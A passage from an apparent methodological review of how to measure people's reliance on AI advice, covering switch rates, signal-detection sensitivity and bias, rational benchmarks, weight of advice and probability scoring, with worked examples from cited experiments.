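corrected rate = (switches + 0.5) ÷ (disagreements + 1)

Someone who never switches in four disagreements gets a corrected rate of 0.10, and someone who never switches in 40 gets 0.01. The *z* values for these rates are −1.28 and −2.25, so the two people's sensitivities could differ by almost 1 just because one of them saw more cases.

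### Reluctance or poor judgement?

*Beyond AI advice* reanalysed ten datasets with more than 41,000 decisions, on subjects including skin cancer, fake videos and news headlines. When people disagreed with the AI, they switched to its answer in 34% of cases when it was right and 20% when it was wrong. The study compared this with a procedure in which nobody sees the AI's answer. If the first person's answer differs from the AI's, a second person decides the case independently to break the tie. The last two rows of the table are calculated from these average rates.

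| | Person who sees the advice | Second person, who does not |
|---|---|---|
| Sided with the AI when it was right | 34% | 71% |
| Sided with the AI when it was wrong | 20% | 53% |
| Sensitivity | 0.43 | 0.48 |
| Bias | 0.63 | −0.31 |

The tie-break procedure was more accurate in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points. The study's explanation is that people who see advice cannot tell right advice from wrong well enough, and also take too little of it. The averages suggest that reluctance matters more, because the second person sided with a right AI twice as often but was hardly better at telling right AI answers from wrong ones. Better discrimination could still have made up for the reluctance. The averages are also rough, because sensitivity and bias differed a lot between datasets, and in four of the ten the researchers had to estimate the switch rates by comparing groups with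 and without advice.

Explanations did not consistently solve either problem. Some datasets included groups that received explanations, and the study found no clear overall pattern in sensitivity or bias across these 16 groups.

The same formulas apply to experiments that reported only the two rates. In the hotel-review experiment by Schemmer and colleagues, sensitivity was higher when influential words were highlighted (0.23 versus 0.04) and bias was lower (0.40 versus 0.56). This supports their view that the highlighting did more than make people switch, though a difference of this size could be due to chance. The rates of 76% and 82% from the fifth conversation in the experiment by Jones and colleagues give a sensitivity of −0.21, so those participants showed no sign of telling good arguments from bad.

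Researchers also apply signal detection to the task itself. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, asked 290 people whether a theme was present in a set of 16 words. A hit was correctly saying that a theme was present, regardless of the AI's advice. People who received AI recommendations had a lower threshold for saying that a theme was present than people who had no AI, by 0.19 to 0.34 depending on the interface. The researchers detected no differences in sensitivity or overall accuracy. Participants with more relevant knowledge had higher sensitivity, but their knowledge did not predict their threshold. An AI can therefore change which mistakes people make without changing how many. The two switch rates would not show this, because neither separates switches to "yes" from switches to "no".

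Some interventions improve discrimination. *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026) tested a course on spotting AI-generated images and found that sensitivity rose by 0.36. The course showed 50 AI-generated images and only seven real ones, which might have taught people to answer "AI" more often, but the shift in bias towards that answer was 0.12 and could have been chance.

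### How accuracy can rise without better judgement

Schoeffer and colleagues show how an intervention can raise accuracy just by making people follow the AI more. Their framework is for one-step designs with yes/no answers, so it uses adherence, the share of all advice that people follow (the agreement fraction), instead of switching. Let *p* be the AI's accuracy and *A* the adherence. Someone who cannot tell right advice from wrong follows the same share of each, and can expect

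final accuracy = (1 − *p*) + (2*p* − 1) × *A*

If the AI is right more than half the time, 2*p* − 1 is positive, and accuracy rises steadily with adherence. With an AI that is right 70% of the time, such a person would be expected to score 50% by following half the advice, 58% by following 70% of it, and 70%, matching the AI, only by following all of it.

Two interventions can therefore raise accuracy equally for very different reasons. In an example from Schoeffer and colleagues, people follow half of this AI's advice and score 50%. One type of explanation raises their score to 60% by helping them tell correct advice from incorrect, even though they now follow only 30% of the advice. Another also raises it to 60%, but by getting them to follow 90% of the advice, and the 10% they still reject is all correct.

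Three figures that many studies publish are enough to tell these situations apart:

right advice followed = (final accuracy + adherence + AI accuracy − 1) ÷ 2

All four figures are shares of all cases. Subtracting the result from adherence gives the share of cases in which people followed wrong advice, so researchers can reanalyse older yes/no experiments without the original data.

Schoeffer and colleagues also propose a score for the quality of reliance, *Q*. It runs from 0, for the lowest final accuracy possible at a given level of adherence, to 1, for the highest. They write that *Q* does not depend on the AI's accuracy and so allows comparisons between studies. This seems to be wrong, because *Q* varies with both adherence and the AI's accuracy even for someone who cannot discriminate at all. With the 70% AI, that person scores 0.50 by following half the advice but 0.30 by following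 70% of it. When they compared two experiments, *Q* was 0.22 to 0.29 in one and 0.50 to 0.53 in the other. By their formula, people with no discrimination would have scored about 0.33 and 0.43, so part of the difference comes from the measure itself. Sensitivity is easier to compare in this respect, since it is always 0 for people with no discrimination.

The argument carries over to two-step designs with one important change. Let *q* be the share of disagreements in which the model is right, and *s* the switch fraction of someone who switches equally often for right and wrong advice. In a yes/no task,

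disagreements answered correctly = (1 − *q*) + (2*q* − 1) × *s*

More switching now helps only if the model is right in more than half of the disagreements, which means it must be more accurate than the person. Someone who is right 80% of the time would lower their score by switching indiscriminately to the answers of a model that is right 70% of the time.

If person A had made the same 22 switches at random among the 38 disagreements, they would have scored about 75.8 on average instead of 78. So nearly six of the eight extra right answers came from simply switching to a more accurate model, and about two came from choosing when to switch.

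Sensitivity scores do not carry over between one-step and two-step experiments, because one-step sensitivity includes people's own skill at the task. Suppose someone ignores the AI and gets 70% of yes/no cases right, whether the AI is right or wrong. In a one-step experiment, they appear to follow 70% of right advice and 30% of wrong advice, which gives a sensitivity of 1.05. In a two-step experiment, the same person never switches.

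### Four interfaces for judging used cars

The used-car experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* is a real case in which accuracy rose mainly through adherence. It had a one-step design, with 60 participants for each of four interfaces. The simplest interface showed only the AI's overall verdict on the price. The others added separate verdicts on the photographs and technical details, a written explanation, or both. The last two columns are calculated from the rates in the table.

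| Interface | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice | Final answers correct | Sensitivity | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall verdict | 67.8% | 56.2% | 61.8% | 0.31 | −0.31 |
| With separate verdicts | 72.1% | 63.6% | 63.1% | 0.24 | −0.47 |
| With explanation | 71.9% | 60.0% | 63.9% | 0.33 | −0.42 |
| With both | 77.4% | 64.6% | 66.9% | 0.38 | −0.56 |

The study measures appropriate reliance by the share of correct final answers, and the richest interface scored highest. But participants followed 9.6 percentage points more of the right advice with it than with the simplest interface, and also 8.4 points more of the wrong advice. The AI was right three times out of four, so the first increase affected more answers than the second. By the formula from Schoeffer and colleagues, the increase in adherence alone would raise the share of correct answers by 4.6 points, and the actual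 rise was 5.1.

Even with the best interface, participants scored eight points below the 75% they would have reached by accepting every verdict. But accepting every verdict would hardly be good oversight. Raees and Papangelis say that people who follow every suggestion from an accurate system are showing compliance, not appropriate reliance.

The experiment does not rule out a real improvement in discrimination. Each group made only 240 decisions on wrong advice, so the 0.07 difference in sensitivity between the simplest and richest interfaces has a standard error of at least 0.13. A true gain of 0.3 is compatible with the data.

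When the two separate verdicts on a car agreed, showing them raised the share of right advice that participants followed from 70.8% to 80.0%, and the share of wrong advice they followed from 62.5% to 75.0%. Showing them made almost no difference when they conflicted. Participants seem to have taken agreement as confirmation, although in this experiment agreement did not indicate that the AI was right.

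To tell right advice from wrong, people may need information that differs between the two. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), 110 participants received advice from AIs that differed in how well their confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. With AI accuracy held at 66%, participants were more accurate after advice from an AI whose confidence was more informative. A likely explanation is that they could better tell right advice from wrong, but final accuracy alone can't rule out a change in how often they switched.

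### What a study should report

A two-step study should report both switch rates and the number of disagreements each is based on. It should also report sensitivity, bias, and the scores participants would have achieved by never switching and by always switching. For person A, the report would look like this.

| Measure | Person A |
|---|---|
| Correct-switch rate | 15/24 = 0.63 |
| Wrong-switch rate | 7/14 = 0.50 |
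| Sensitivity | 0.32 |
| Bias | −0.16 |
| Right answers if A never switched | 70 |
| Right answers with A's actual switches | 78 |
| Right answers if A always switched | 80 |

The two benchmarks show that A gained from the advice but would have gained more by taking all of it. A's sensitivity and bias suggest that A had a modest ability to tell right advice from wrong and was slightly inclined to switch. However, the 95% confidence interval for A's sensitivity runs from about −0.5 to 1.2, so 38 disagreements are far too few to judge one person's sensitivity. Researchers can estimate it more precisely for a group, preferably with a statistical model that gives each person their own threshold.

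A one-step study can report how often people followed right and wrong advice. People who always accepted the advice would score the same as the AI. Measuring how they would score without the AI requires a separate group that gets no advice. The used-car experiment had no such group, so it can't show whether any of the four interfaces made participants more accurate than they would have been on their own.

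## How much switching would be right?

The scores so far count a switch as a mistake whenever the model turns out to be wrong. But a person is sensible to take the advice of a model that is nearly always right, even when that advice turns out to be bad. To say whether people switch too much or too little, researchers need to know how often a sensible person would switch, given what that person could know at the time.

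### Grading the outcome or the strategy

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) distinguishes two ways of grading reliance. Outcome grading, the usual approach, judges a decision by whether the advice turned out to be right. Under strategy grading, reliance is appropriate if the person accepted advice when they could expect the AI to outperform them, and rejected it otherwise.

Fok and Weld's main objection to outcome grading is that it can give opposite marks to the same decision. Suppose a bank receives two identical loan applications, and the AI predicts that neither borrower will default. One repays and the other defaults. Under outcome grading, a loan officer who followed the advice both times relied on it appropriately in the first case and over-relied in the second. Fok and Weld also imagine a person who is right 60% of the time and an AI that is right 99.999% of the time.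 If the person is unsure and takes the AI's answer, this counts as over-reliance under outcome grading on the one occasion in 100,000 when the AI is wrong.

The objection is weaker for tasks like mazes and logic puzzles, where a careful person could have found the right answer. Luck also matters less when researchers compare large groups on the same cases, because it affects the groups alike. Outcome grading remains the norm, and all three views of appropriate reliance that Raees and Papangelis describe use it.

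Neither kind of grading measures how good the final decisions are, as another of Fok and Weld's examples shows. Avery and Blake sort images into 1,000 categories, and alone they are right 80% and 50% of the time. Their AI is right only 10% of the time, but its explanations let them see exactly when. Both accept its advice only when it is right, which raises Avery's accuracy to 82% and Blake's to 55%. Fok and Weld point out that both have near-perfect outcome-graded reliance. Their strategy-graded reliance is perfect too.

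Strategy grading also requires deciding what information the person's expectations should be based on. Fok and Weld list several possibilities, including the AI's past record and the features of the case. Someone who looks only at past records can do no better than always following whichever has the better record, themselves or the AI. Someone who also looks at the case can sometimes do better than either would alone, as photographers do when they trust a camera's automatic exposure except in snow.

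### The odds in a disagreement

For yes/no questions, the simplest version of the right strategy follows from two numbers. Let *a* be the model's accuracy and *h* the person's accuracy alone, and suppose their errors are unrelated. They disagree when exactly one of them is right. The model is right and the person wrong in a share *a*(1 − *h*) of all cases, and the reverse happens in a share *h*(1 − *a*). Therefore

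chance that the model is right, given a disagreement = *a*(1 − *h*) ÷ [*a*(1 − *h*) + *h*(1 − *a*)]

The table applies this to a model that is right 80% of the time.

| Person's accuracy alone | Disagreements, share of all cases | Chance that the model is right | Best policy without other clues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 44% | 0.73 | Always switch |
| 70% | 38% | 0.63 | Always switch |
| 80% | 32% | 0.50 | Makes no difference |
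| 90% | 26% | 0.31 | Never switch |

Without clues about individual cases, the best switch fraction is therefore 1 for anyone less accurate than the model and 0 for anyone more accurate. The person who is right 70% of the time should switch in every disagreement. Their wrong-switch rate would then be 1, which counts as the worst possible over-reliance under outcome grading.

Errors are often related, because some cases are hard for everyone. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) measures this by how much more often the person and the AI are both wrong than they would be if their errors were unrelated. If this excess is *c*, both kinds of disagreement become rarer by *c*, and the chance that the model is right becomes

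[*a*(1 − *h*) − *c*] ÷ [*a*(1 − *h*) + *h*(1 − *a*) − 2*c*]

With *c* at 0.05, the chance rises from 0.63 to 0.68 for the person who is right 70% of the time and falls from 0.31 to 0.19 for the one who is right 90% of the time. Shared errors therefore strengthen the case for following whichever of the two is more accurate, and leave less to gain from choosing case by case. If the first person always picked the right side in a disagreement, their final accuracy would be 94% with unrelated errors but 89% with shared errors.

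People may not notice when an AI's advice is partly based on facts they have already used. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) models a decision-maker who treats such advice as independent evidence. For example, a doctor might read a test result, hear from an AI that has read the same result, and in effect count it twice. In the model, advice from a weak AI can then make decisions worse even though it contains useful information.

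### Clues about the case

A switch fraction between 0 and 1 is sensible when a person has clues about individual cases. Suppose person A from the earlier examples, who is right in 70 of 100 cases, is judging photographs, half of them clear and half blurred. The model is right in 80 of the 100 cases and is equally accurate on both kinds.

| | Clear photographs | Blurred photographs |
|---|---|---|
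| Cases | 50 | 50 |
| A's accuracy alone | 90% | 50% |
| Model's accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Disagreements in which the model was right | 4 | 20 |
| Disagreements in which the model was wrong | 9 | 5 |
| Chance that the model is right | 0.31 | 0.80 |

A should keep their answer in all 13 disagreements about clear photographs and switch in all 25 about blurred ones. That gives a switch fraction of 25/38, or 0.66, and 85 right answers, compared with 80 from always switching and 70 from never switching. This policy still has a wrong-switch rate of 5/14, or 0.36. A could lower that rate only by losing right answers elsewhere or by finding better clues.

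### A benchmark for switching

Guo and colleagues found a way to grade strategies by calculation, in response to a contradiction in earlier research. People who get advice from an AI often score lower than the AI alone, which suggests that they should follow it more. Yet under the usual definition of appropriate reliance, most of their losses often count as the result of following wrong advice, which suggests that they should follow it less.

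In their framework, a person's reliance level is the switch fraction expressed as a probability. They compare it with the choices of an imaginary rational decision-maker, who must pick either the person's initial answer or the model's. This decision-maker sees the case and both answers, and knows how often the person and the model are each right in cases of that kind.

Without looking at individual cases, the rational decision-maker does best by always following whichever is more accurate, the person or the model. Guo and colleagues call the resulting score the rational baseline, and for person A it is 80. If the rational decision-maker can also use the clues in each case, the score rises to 85, which is called the rational benchmark. The difference of 5 is the most that A and the model could gain from being combined in this way.

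The rational decision-maker's switch fraction, here 0.66, is the appropriate reliance level. People over-rely if they switch more often than this and under-rely if they switch less often. Over-reliance thus describes a person's overall rate of switching and no longer applies to a single decision. With a switch fraction of 0.58 (22 of 38 disagreements), A under-relied slightly.

The last step is to find out how much this matters. Guo and colleagues calculate what the rational decision-maker would score if limited to the person's actual rate of switching. With 22 switches, the best choice is to use them all on blurred photographs, which gives an expected 83.2 right answers. A's actual score was 78. The total shortfall can now be divided in two:

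reliance loss = (rational benchmark − best score at the person's switching rate) ÷ possible gain = (85 − 83.2) ÷ 5 = 0.36

discrimination loss = (best score at the person's switching rate − actual score) ÷ possible gain = (83.2 − 78) ÷ 5 = 1.04

A lost 1.8 answers by switching too rarely and 5.2 by switching in the wrong cases. Persuading A to trust the model more would address only the smaller loss. The two losses add up to more than 1 because A scored below the baseline.

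Guo and colleagues measure both losses in payoffs because distance from the appropriate rate can be misleading. If the person and the model are both guessing, every rate of switching leads to the same poor score, so someone far from the "appropriate" rate loses nothing.

### Three reanalyses

Guo and colleagues applied the framework to three published experiments. In the first, by Vivian Lai and Chenhao Tan, participants judged whether hotel reviews were genuine. Lai and Tan had found that people did better when the AI gave them more help. The reanalysis showed that the AI was so much more accurate than the participants that even a rational decision-maker would have gained very little by also considering their answers. Always following the AI beat almost everything participants did. An experiment like this can show whether people defer to a better judge, but it provides little evidence about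 whether people and AI do better together.

Participants who saw the AI's accuracy had a smaller discrimination loss than those who saw a heatmap of influential words, and a similar reliance loss. Guo and colleagues suggest that the accuracy figure helped people tell when the AI was more likely to be right than they were. The figure was the same for every review, so it is unclear how it did this. Perhaps it led people to overrule the AI only when they were especially sure.

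In the second experiment, Gagan Bansal and colleagues gave people multiple-choice questions from a law-school admission test and an AI about as accurate as they were. People with the AI outperformed both the AI and people working alone, but explanations did not improve their performance further. The researchers suspected that explanations caused over-reliance, because explanations helped when the AI was right and hurt when it was wrong.

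The reanalysis confirmed that participants switched more often than the rational decision-maker would have, with or without explanations. But a rational decision-maker made to switch as often as they did would have scored almost as well as one free to choose, so nearly all of the participants' loss came from following the AI on the wrong questions. Warning participants to be more sceptical in general would therefore have helped less than showing them which answers to doubt.

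However, people do not generally switch too much. In the ten datasets of *Beyond AI advice*, where the AI was right 77% of the time, they seem to have switched too little.

Guo and colleagues' third reanalysis used the re-arrest experiment by Fogliato and colleagues. Participants who answered before seeing the tool's estimate had a lower reliance loss but a slightly higher discrimination loss than those who saw it immediately. Answering first may have brought their overall use of the tool closer to the right level without helping them see when it was wrong. Participants also made better use of the tool when estimating probabilities than when answering yes or no.

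### What the benchmark requires

The calculation needs the correct answers, a payoff for each kind of result, and the person's initial answers. The framework also allows only two choices, which excludes people who move to a third option or settle on a number between their own estimate and the model's.

The benchmark depends heavily on how finely researchers divide the cases. If they treat every photograph as its own category, the benchmark is based on who turned out to be right about each one. For person A, it rises from 85 to 94, the score possible with perfect hindsight. The best score with 22 switches becomes 92, so the reliance loss is 2 answers and the discrimination loss is 14. Discrimination now accounts for 88% of A's shortfall instead of 74%, although A's behaviour is the same.

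Guo and colleagues call this problem overfitting and treat the result as an upper bound, which they used for their main figures in all three experiments. They repeated the analysis after grouping similar cases, using separate data to check that the groups were not too small, and reached the same conclusions. The law-test result therefore doesn't depend entirely on hindsight, but the exact size of each loss is uncertain.

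A coarser division can have the opposite fault of leaving out clues that a person could see. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) adopts the definition from Guo and colleagues because a standard for reliance should reflect the limited information available when people decide. The definition does so only partly, because its rational decision-maker doesn't know the outcome in advance but does know how accurate the person and the model are on each kind of case. Participants in experiments often know neither. If nobody told person A how well the model handles blurred photographs, it may have been reasonable for A to keep an answer about one of them.

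The discrimination loss also doesn't show what went wrong. Guo and colleagues note that people may misjudge the model's chance of being right or their own, and that these mistakes need different remedies.

Later work tries to identify information that people overlook or underuse. *Unexploited Information Value in Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) calculates how much a rational decision-maker's payoff would rise if they had a given piece of information in addition to people's decisions. If the gain is large, people are probably not making full use of that information, and an explanation could draw attention to it. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) extends this to individual cases. It also finds that joint performance improved more when the AI model had more information that people lacked. Designers therefore have a reason to choose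 a model for what it adds to people's knowledge as well as for its accuracy.

### Stakes

When some mistakes are worse than others, a person can be right to reject advice that is probably correct. Let *p* be the chance that the model is right in a disagreement. Switching is worthwhile if

*p* × cost of wrongly keeping the answer > (1 − *p*) × cost of wrongly switching

Suppose missing a skin cancer is ten times as bad as a false alarm. Someone who first answered "benign" should switch to "cancer" if the model has more than a 9% chance of being right. Someone who first answered "cancer" should switch to "benign" only if that chance is above 91%. If the model has a 63% chance of being right in both cases, only the first person should switch.

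Participants in the skin-image experiment by Cao and colleagues were also less willing to give up an initial answer of "cancer". Under a benchmark that gives all right answers equal value, some of this caution would count as under-reliance. Researchers therefore need to choose payoffs that match the decision they want to study and report switches in each direction separately.

### The cost of checking

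The rational decision-maker in the framework takes in every clue without effort. Real people need time to check advice and may reasonably decide that a small improvement in accuracy is not worth the time.

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) tested whether people weigh effort against benefit in this way. Across five experiments, 731 online participants tried to find which of four possible exits from a maze was the true one, with suggestions from a simulated AI whose accuracy was usually 80%. When participants saw only the suggestion, they followed wrong ones more often in medium-sized mazes than in small ones. Drawing the AI's route on the maze reduced over-reliance in large mazes, where it saved the most work, but made no detectable difference in small and medium ones.

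Routes written out as directions, such as "left, up, right", led to more over-reliance than routes drawn on the maze. In a small exploratory test, the route turned blue after it crossed a wall, which made the error obvious, and none of the 15 participants followed a wrong suggestion. Participants also followed fewer wrong suggestions when a correct answer earned 50 cents than when it earned one cent.

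The last experiment measured how many credits participants would give up for an explanation. They could solve a maze for 100 credits with only the AI's suggestion, or for fewer credits with an explanation as well. They gave up about 17 more credits for an explanation in medium mazes than in small ones, and about 19 more for a drawn route than for a written one.

These results show that people consider effort and reward when deciding how carefully to check, but not that they check the right amount. Someone who checks more carefully for 50 cents may still check too little. The mazes were also unusually easy to check, because every wrong route passed through a wall. Vasconcelos and colleagues caution that the results may not apply to high-stakes decisions or to tasks without a clear answer.

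Fok and Weld argue that explanations help people with AI outperform both people alone and the AI alone only if the explanations make the answer easier to verify. They list 29 tasks from earlier experiments. People with AI outperformed both in all five tasks where Fok and Weld judged that the explanation allowed verification. They did so in only three of the other 24, and in those three they also did so without explanations. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld classified the explanations themselves after the results were published.

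Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, calculates when checking is worth the time. The model concerns work that an AI drafts and a person reviews. If an error is present, finding it takes *κ* minutes on average. Repairing it takes *R* minutes, and missing it costs *C* minutes later. Checking pays only if the share of drafts with an error is above

*κ* ÷ (*C* − *R*)

If finding an error takes 5 minutes, repairing it takes 10 and missing it wastes 600, the threshold is 5/590, or about 0.85%. If missing an error wastes only 60 minutes, the threshold rises to 10%, and a reviewer could sensibly accept drafts without checking them from an AI that makes an error in one draft in twelve.

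Such a reviewer would follow all of the AI's wrong advice, which outcome grading would score as complete over-reliance. But the reviewer has to know the error rate, and misjudging it can waste a lot of time. In the 600-minute example, suppose 9% of drafts contain an error. A reviewer who thinks the figure is 0.9% loses an average of 33.5 more minutes per draft than one who knows the true rate, while a reviewer who thinks it is 90% loses only 7 more. Showing with 95% confidence that an AI's error rate is below the 0.85% threshold would take 352 checked drafts with no errors. Lijo tested some of the model's predictions on AI reviewers but not on people, so the model is a guide to what would be sensible, not evidence of what people do.

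A disagreement is an easily noticed warning that something needs checking. In person A's 100 cases, the model was wrong in 6 of the 62 where they agreed (10%) and in 14 of the 38 where they disagreed (37%). If A has time to check only some of the answers, A should start with the disagreements.

The right amount of checking also depends on who bears the effort and who bears the harm from failure. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who can do a task alone, hand it to an AI, or hand it over and verify the result. The worker and the employer both want the task done correctly, but the worker bears more of the effort and the employer more of the harm from failure. In the paper's main numerical example, an extra unit of effort is worthwhile for the worker only if it raises the chance of success by at least 7 percentage points. For the employer,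 a rise of just over 1 point is enough. Even a worker who fully understands the AI may therefore check less than the employer would like, and better information about the AI's accuracy would not remove that difference.

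## Which other measures of behaviour could replace it?

The switch fraction requires people to give an initial answer, which can change how they use the advice. It also counts changes of mind that the advice didn't cause as reliance, misses influence that leaves the answer unchanged, and is calculated from different cases for different people. Other measures avoid some of these problems, but none avoids them all, and most need data that a simple two-step experiment does not collect.

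### Weight of advice

When the answer is a number, such as a price or a distance, researchers can record how far a person moves towards the advice:

**Weight of advice** = (final answer − initial answer) ÷ (advice − initial answer)

*Decline, Adopt, or Compromise* (Himmelstein and Budescu, 2022) gives the example of someone who first estimates 150, receives advice of 163 and settles on 155. This person moved 5 of the 13 units, so the weight is 0.38. Ignoring the advice would give 0 and adopting it would give 1.

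Campagner and colleagues call the measure informative only for numerical answers. When a person and the AI disagree on a yes/no question, the weight is 1 if the person switches and 0 if they don't, so its average over disagreements is the switch fraction. With numerical answers, it also captures partial movement toward the advice.

The average weight is commonly between 0.2 and 0.3. If a person and an adviser are equally accurate and their errors are unrelated, the person does best to move halfway, so psychologists usually take the low averages as a sign that people favour their own judgement too much. *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026) found a similar pattern when people chose a pension portfolio with AI advice: most moved in the recommended direction but kept considerable weight on their initial choice. They also often made changes that the AI had not recommended, which a single weight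 cannot describe. Everyone received AI advice, so the experiment cannot show how many of these changes people would have made without it.

The weight can swing widely when the initial answer is close to the advice. Suppose someone first says 150 and the advice is 152. If they round their final answer up to 155, the weight is 2.5, and if they go down to 149, it is −0.5. Researchers often limit the values to between 0 and 1, which turns these two small adjustments into complete adoption and complete rejection. The formula that Campagner and colleagues give ignores the direction of movement, so someone who moved away from advice of 163, from 150 to 145, would still score 0.38.

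People also treat advice differently when it is close to their own estimate, as Schultze, Rakotoarisoa and Schulz-Hardt (2015) found in *Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization*. In their first experiment, 27 students estimated distances between European capitals. The students believed their advice came from an earlier participant, but a computer produced it by raising or lowering their own estimate by 5% to 75%. When the advice was only 5% away, students kept their estimate about 80% of the time. This share fell sharply as the gap grew to 20% and changed little after that. The average weight they gave the advice therefore rose at first and then slowly declined as the gap widened.

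So two groups can have different average weights just because one started closer to the adviser. A weight of 0 also doesn't rule out an effect on confidence. The students' confidence rose most when the advice was close to their own estimate, even though they hardly changed that estimate.

*Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) uses two methods to deal with small gaps. One leaves out gaps of less than five units, limits the remaining weights to between 0 and 1, and averages them. The other looks for the single weight *w* that best fits all the answers, by minimising the sum of

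(final answer − initial answer − *w* × (advice − initial answer))²

This gives answers with large gaps much more influence. Suppose someone moves 5 units when the gap is 2 and 6 units when the gap is 20. The separate weights are 2.5 and 0.3, which average 1.4. The single best-fitting weight is

(2 × 5 + 20 × 6) ÷ (2² + 20²) = 0.32

The result depends mostly on the cases where the person's first estimate was furthest from the advice, so one wild guess or typing error can dominate it.

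An average weight can also describe nobody. If everyone in one group moves 30% of the way, and in another group 30% of people adopt the advice and 70% ignore it, both groups average 0.30. Himmelstein and Budescu point out that weights typically cluster at 0, at 1 and somewhere in between. Their model first estimates whether a person declines, adopts or compromises, and then how far those who compromise move. The average follows from both stages:

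average weight = share who adopt + share who compromise × their average weight

If 50% of people decline the advice, 10% adopt it and 40% compromise by moving 40% of the way towards it, the average shift is 0.10 + 0.40 × 0.40 = 0.26. This is within the usual range, even though half the people ignored the advice.

Separating the stages can change the explanation of a result. Himmelstein and Budescu reanalysed work by Logg and colleagues on "algorithm appreciation", the tendency to prefer advice from an algorithm to advice from a person. They found that the preference arose because people were more likely to adopt an estimate outright when it came from an algorithm, not because people who compromised moved further towards it.

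### Probability reports

For a yes/no question, researchers can ask people how likely they think "yes" is, both before and after the advice. Suppose a radiologist puts the chance of a fracture at 55%, then raises it to 75% after the AI also reports one. The switch fraction leaves this case out because the radiologist's first answer already agreed with the AI's, but comparing the two probabilities reveals that the advice had a considerable effect.

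Researchers can also pay people in a way that rewards honest probabilities. One such rule pays, in dollars,

1 − (reported probability − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 if the correct answer is "yes" and 0 if it is "no". Someone who believes that "yes" has a 70% chance can expect 79 cents for reporting 70%, 75 cents for reporting 50%, and 70 cents for reporting 100%. Their expected payment is always highest when they report what they believe.

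The same score shows whether the advice improved a belief. If the fracture is real, the radiologist's score rises from 0.80 to 0.94. The average change in score over many cases rewards justified confidence and penalises people who become more certain of a mistake.

The method is more demanding for participants, who may find probabilities or the payment rule hard to understand. It also cannot replace a record of decisions. In the re-arrest experiment by Fogliato and colleagues, for example, many participants' yes/no answers did not follow from their own risk estimates. Collecting both estimates and decisions would show whether advice changed participants' beliefs, their decisions or both.

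Researchers sometimes reduce probabilities or similar ratings to yes/no answers. *Beyond AI advice* did this with two datasets, on fake videos and skin cancer, in which people had answered on a sliding scale. After this conversion, a move from 51% to 49% counts as a change of answer but a move from 95% to 55% does not. The study assigned answers at the exact midpoint to one side at random. If it did so separately before and after the advice, someone who never left the midpoint would appear to switch in half of their disagreements with the AI.

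### Comparison with a group that had no advice

*Beyond AI advice* used control groups to estimate acceptance in four of its ten datasets, where different people had decided with and without the AI. For each case, it subtracted the advised group's rate of disagreement with the AI from the control group's rate, then divided the result by the control group's rate. If 40% of the control group and 26% of the advised group disagree with the AI, the acceptance rate is (40 − 26) ÷ 40 = 0.35. The study set the rate to zero when the whole control group agreed with the AI or when the advised group disagreed with it more often than the control group did.

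The study then averaged the results separately for right and wrong advice. In the other six datasets, the same people had answered both without and with advice, so the study could count their switches directly. Two of these datasets came from an experiment in which doctors saw the AI's diagnoses at least two weeks after making their own first diagnoses, so in some of the changes counted as acceptance, the doctors may have changed their minds on their own.

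Across all ten datasets, people accepted right advice 34% of the time and wrong advice 20% of the time, on average. In the tie-break procedure, a second person settles disagreements without seeing the AI's answer. This procedure was 4.45 percentage points more accurate on average, with a plausible range of 3.7 to 5.3.

The acceptance rates show roughly where the difference comes from. The AI contradicted people correctly in about 21% of all cases and wrongly in about 13%. Compared with people working alone, the gains in percentage points are therefore about

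advice: 0.34 × 21 − 0.20 × 13 = 4.5

tie-break: 0.71 × 21 − 0.53 × 13 = 8.0

However, the tie-break procedure had the advantage of a second person's labour in 20% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset, while people with AI advice decided alone. A fairer test would also give the advised person a second human opinion. The procedure's advantage was 8 points when the first person was in the least accurate third and 1.9 points when they were in the most accurate third. This difference is partly because a weak decision-maker is likely to get a better partner.

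Setting negative results to zero can exaggerate acceptance when groups are small. By chance, the group with advice will sometimes disagree with the AI less than the control group and sometimes more, and the rule keeps only the differences that look like acceptance. In the hotel-review dataset, each group had about five people per review. If each person in both groups had a 50% chance of disagreeing with the AI, so that the advice had no effect, the procedure would still produce an average acceptance rate of about 0.19. The problem is much smaller in the other three datasets, which had around 90 or more people per case. Adding up the disagreements over all cases before dividing would largely avoid this exaggeration.

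A comparison between groups suits workplaces where the AI's output is visible from the start, and it does not count people's own second thoughts as reliance. But it gives no score for an individual, and opposite reactions to the advice cancel out. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations but neither changes incentivised behaviour* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people made a donation decision after talking to an AI chatbot, after talking to another person, or without advice. Participants rated the chatbots as more convincing and trustworthy than the human advisers, but donation decisions did not differ between the groups. This makes a large overall effect unlikely, although some people may have given more because of the advice and others less.

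### Estimating the missing initial answers

A statistical model can estimate each person's reliance in a one-step design, if they also answer some questions without advice. Researchers at the University of California, Irvine, published such a model in 2022. They had 60 people sort distorted photographs into 16 categories, such as "cat" or "oven". Participants worked through 48 photographs with AI advice, then 16 without it, and repeated this pattern four times.

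The model first uses the answers without advice to estimate how skilled each person is and how difficult each photograph is. These determine *θ*, the person's chance of being right alone:

log(*θ* ÷ (1 − *θ*)) = *s* × skill − difficulty

The number *s* is larger for photographs that separate skilled from unskilled people more clearly. When advice is present, the model assumes that people keep an answer the AI shares, and otherwise switch to the AI's answer with probability *α*. When the AI is right, it follows that

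chance of a right final answer = *θ* + (1 − *θ*) × *α*

If someone would be right 60% of the time alone and is right 80% of the time when the advice is right, *α* is (0.80 − 0.60) ÷ (1 − 0.60) = 0.50. The reasoning is the same as in the comparison between groups, except that the model predicts what each person would have answered alone for each photograph. The model also lets *α* vary with the AI's accuracy, the AI's confidence and the person's own confidence. It must also estimate the person's confidence before they see the advice.

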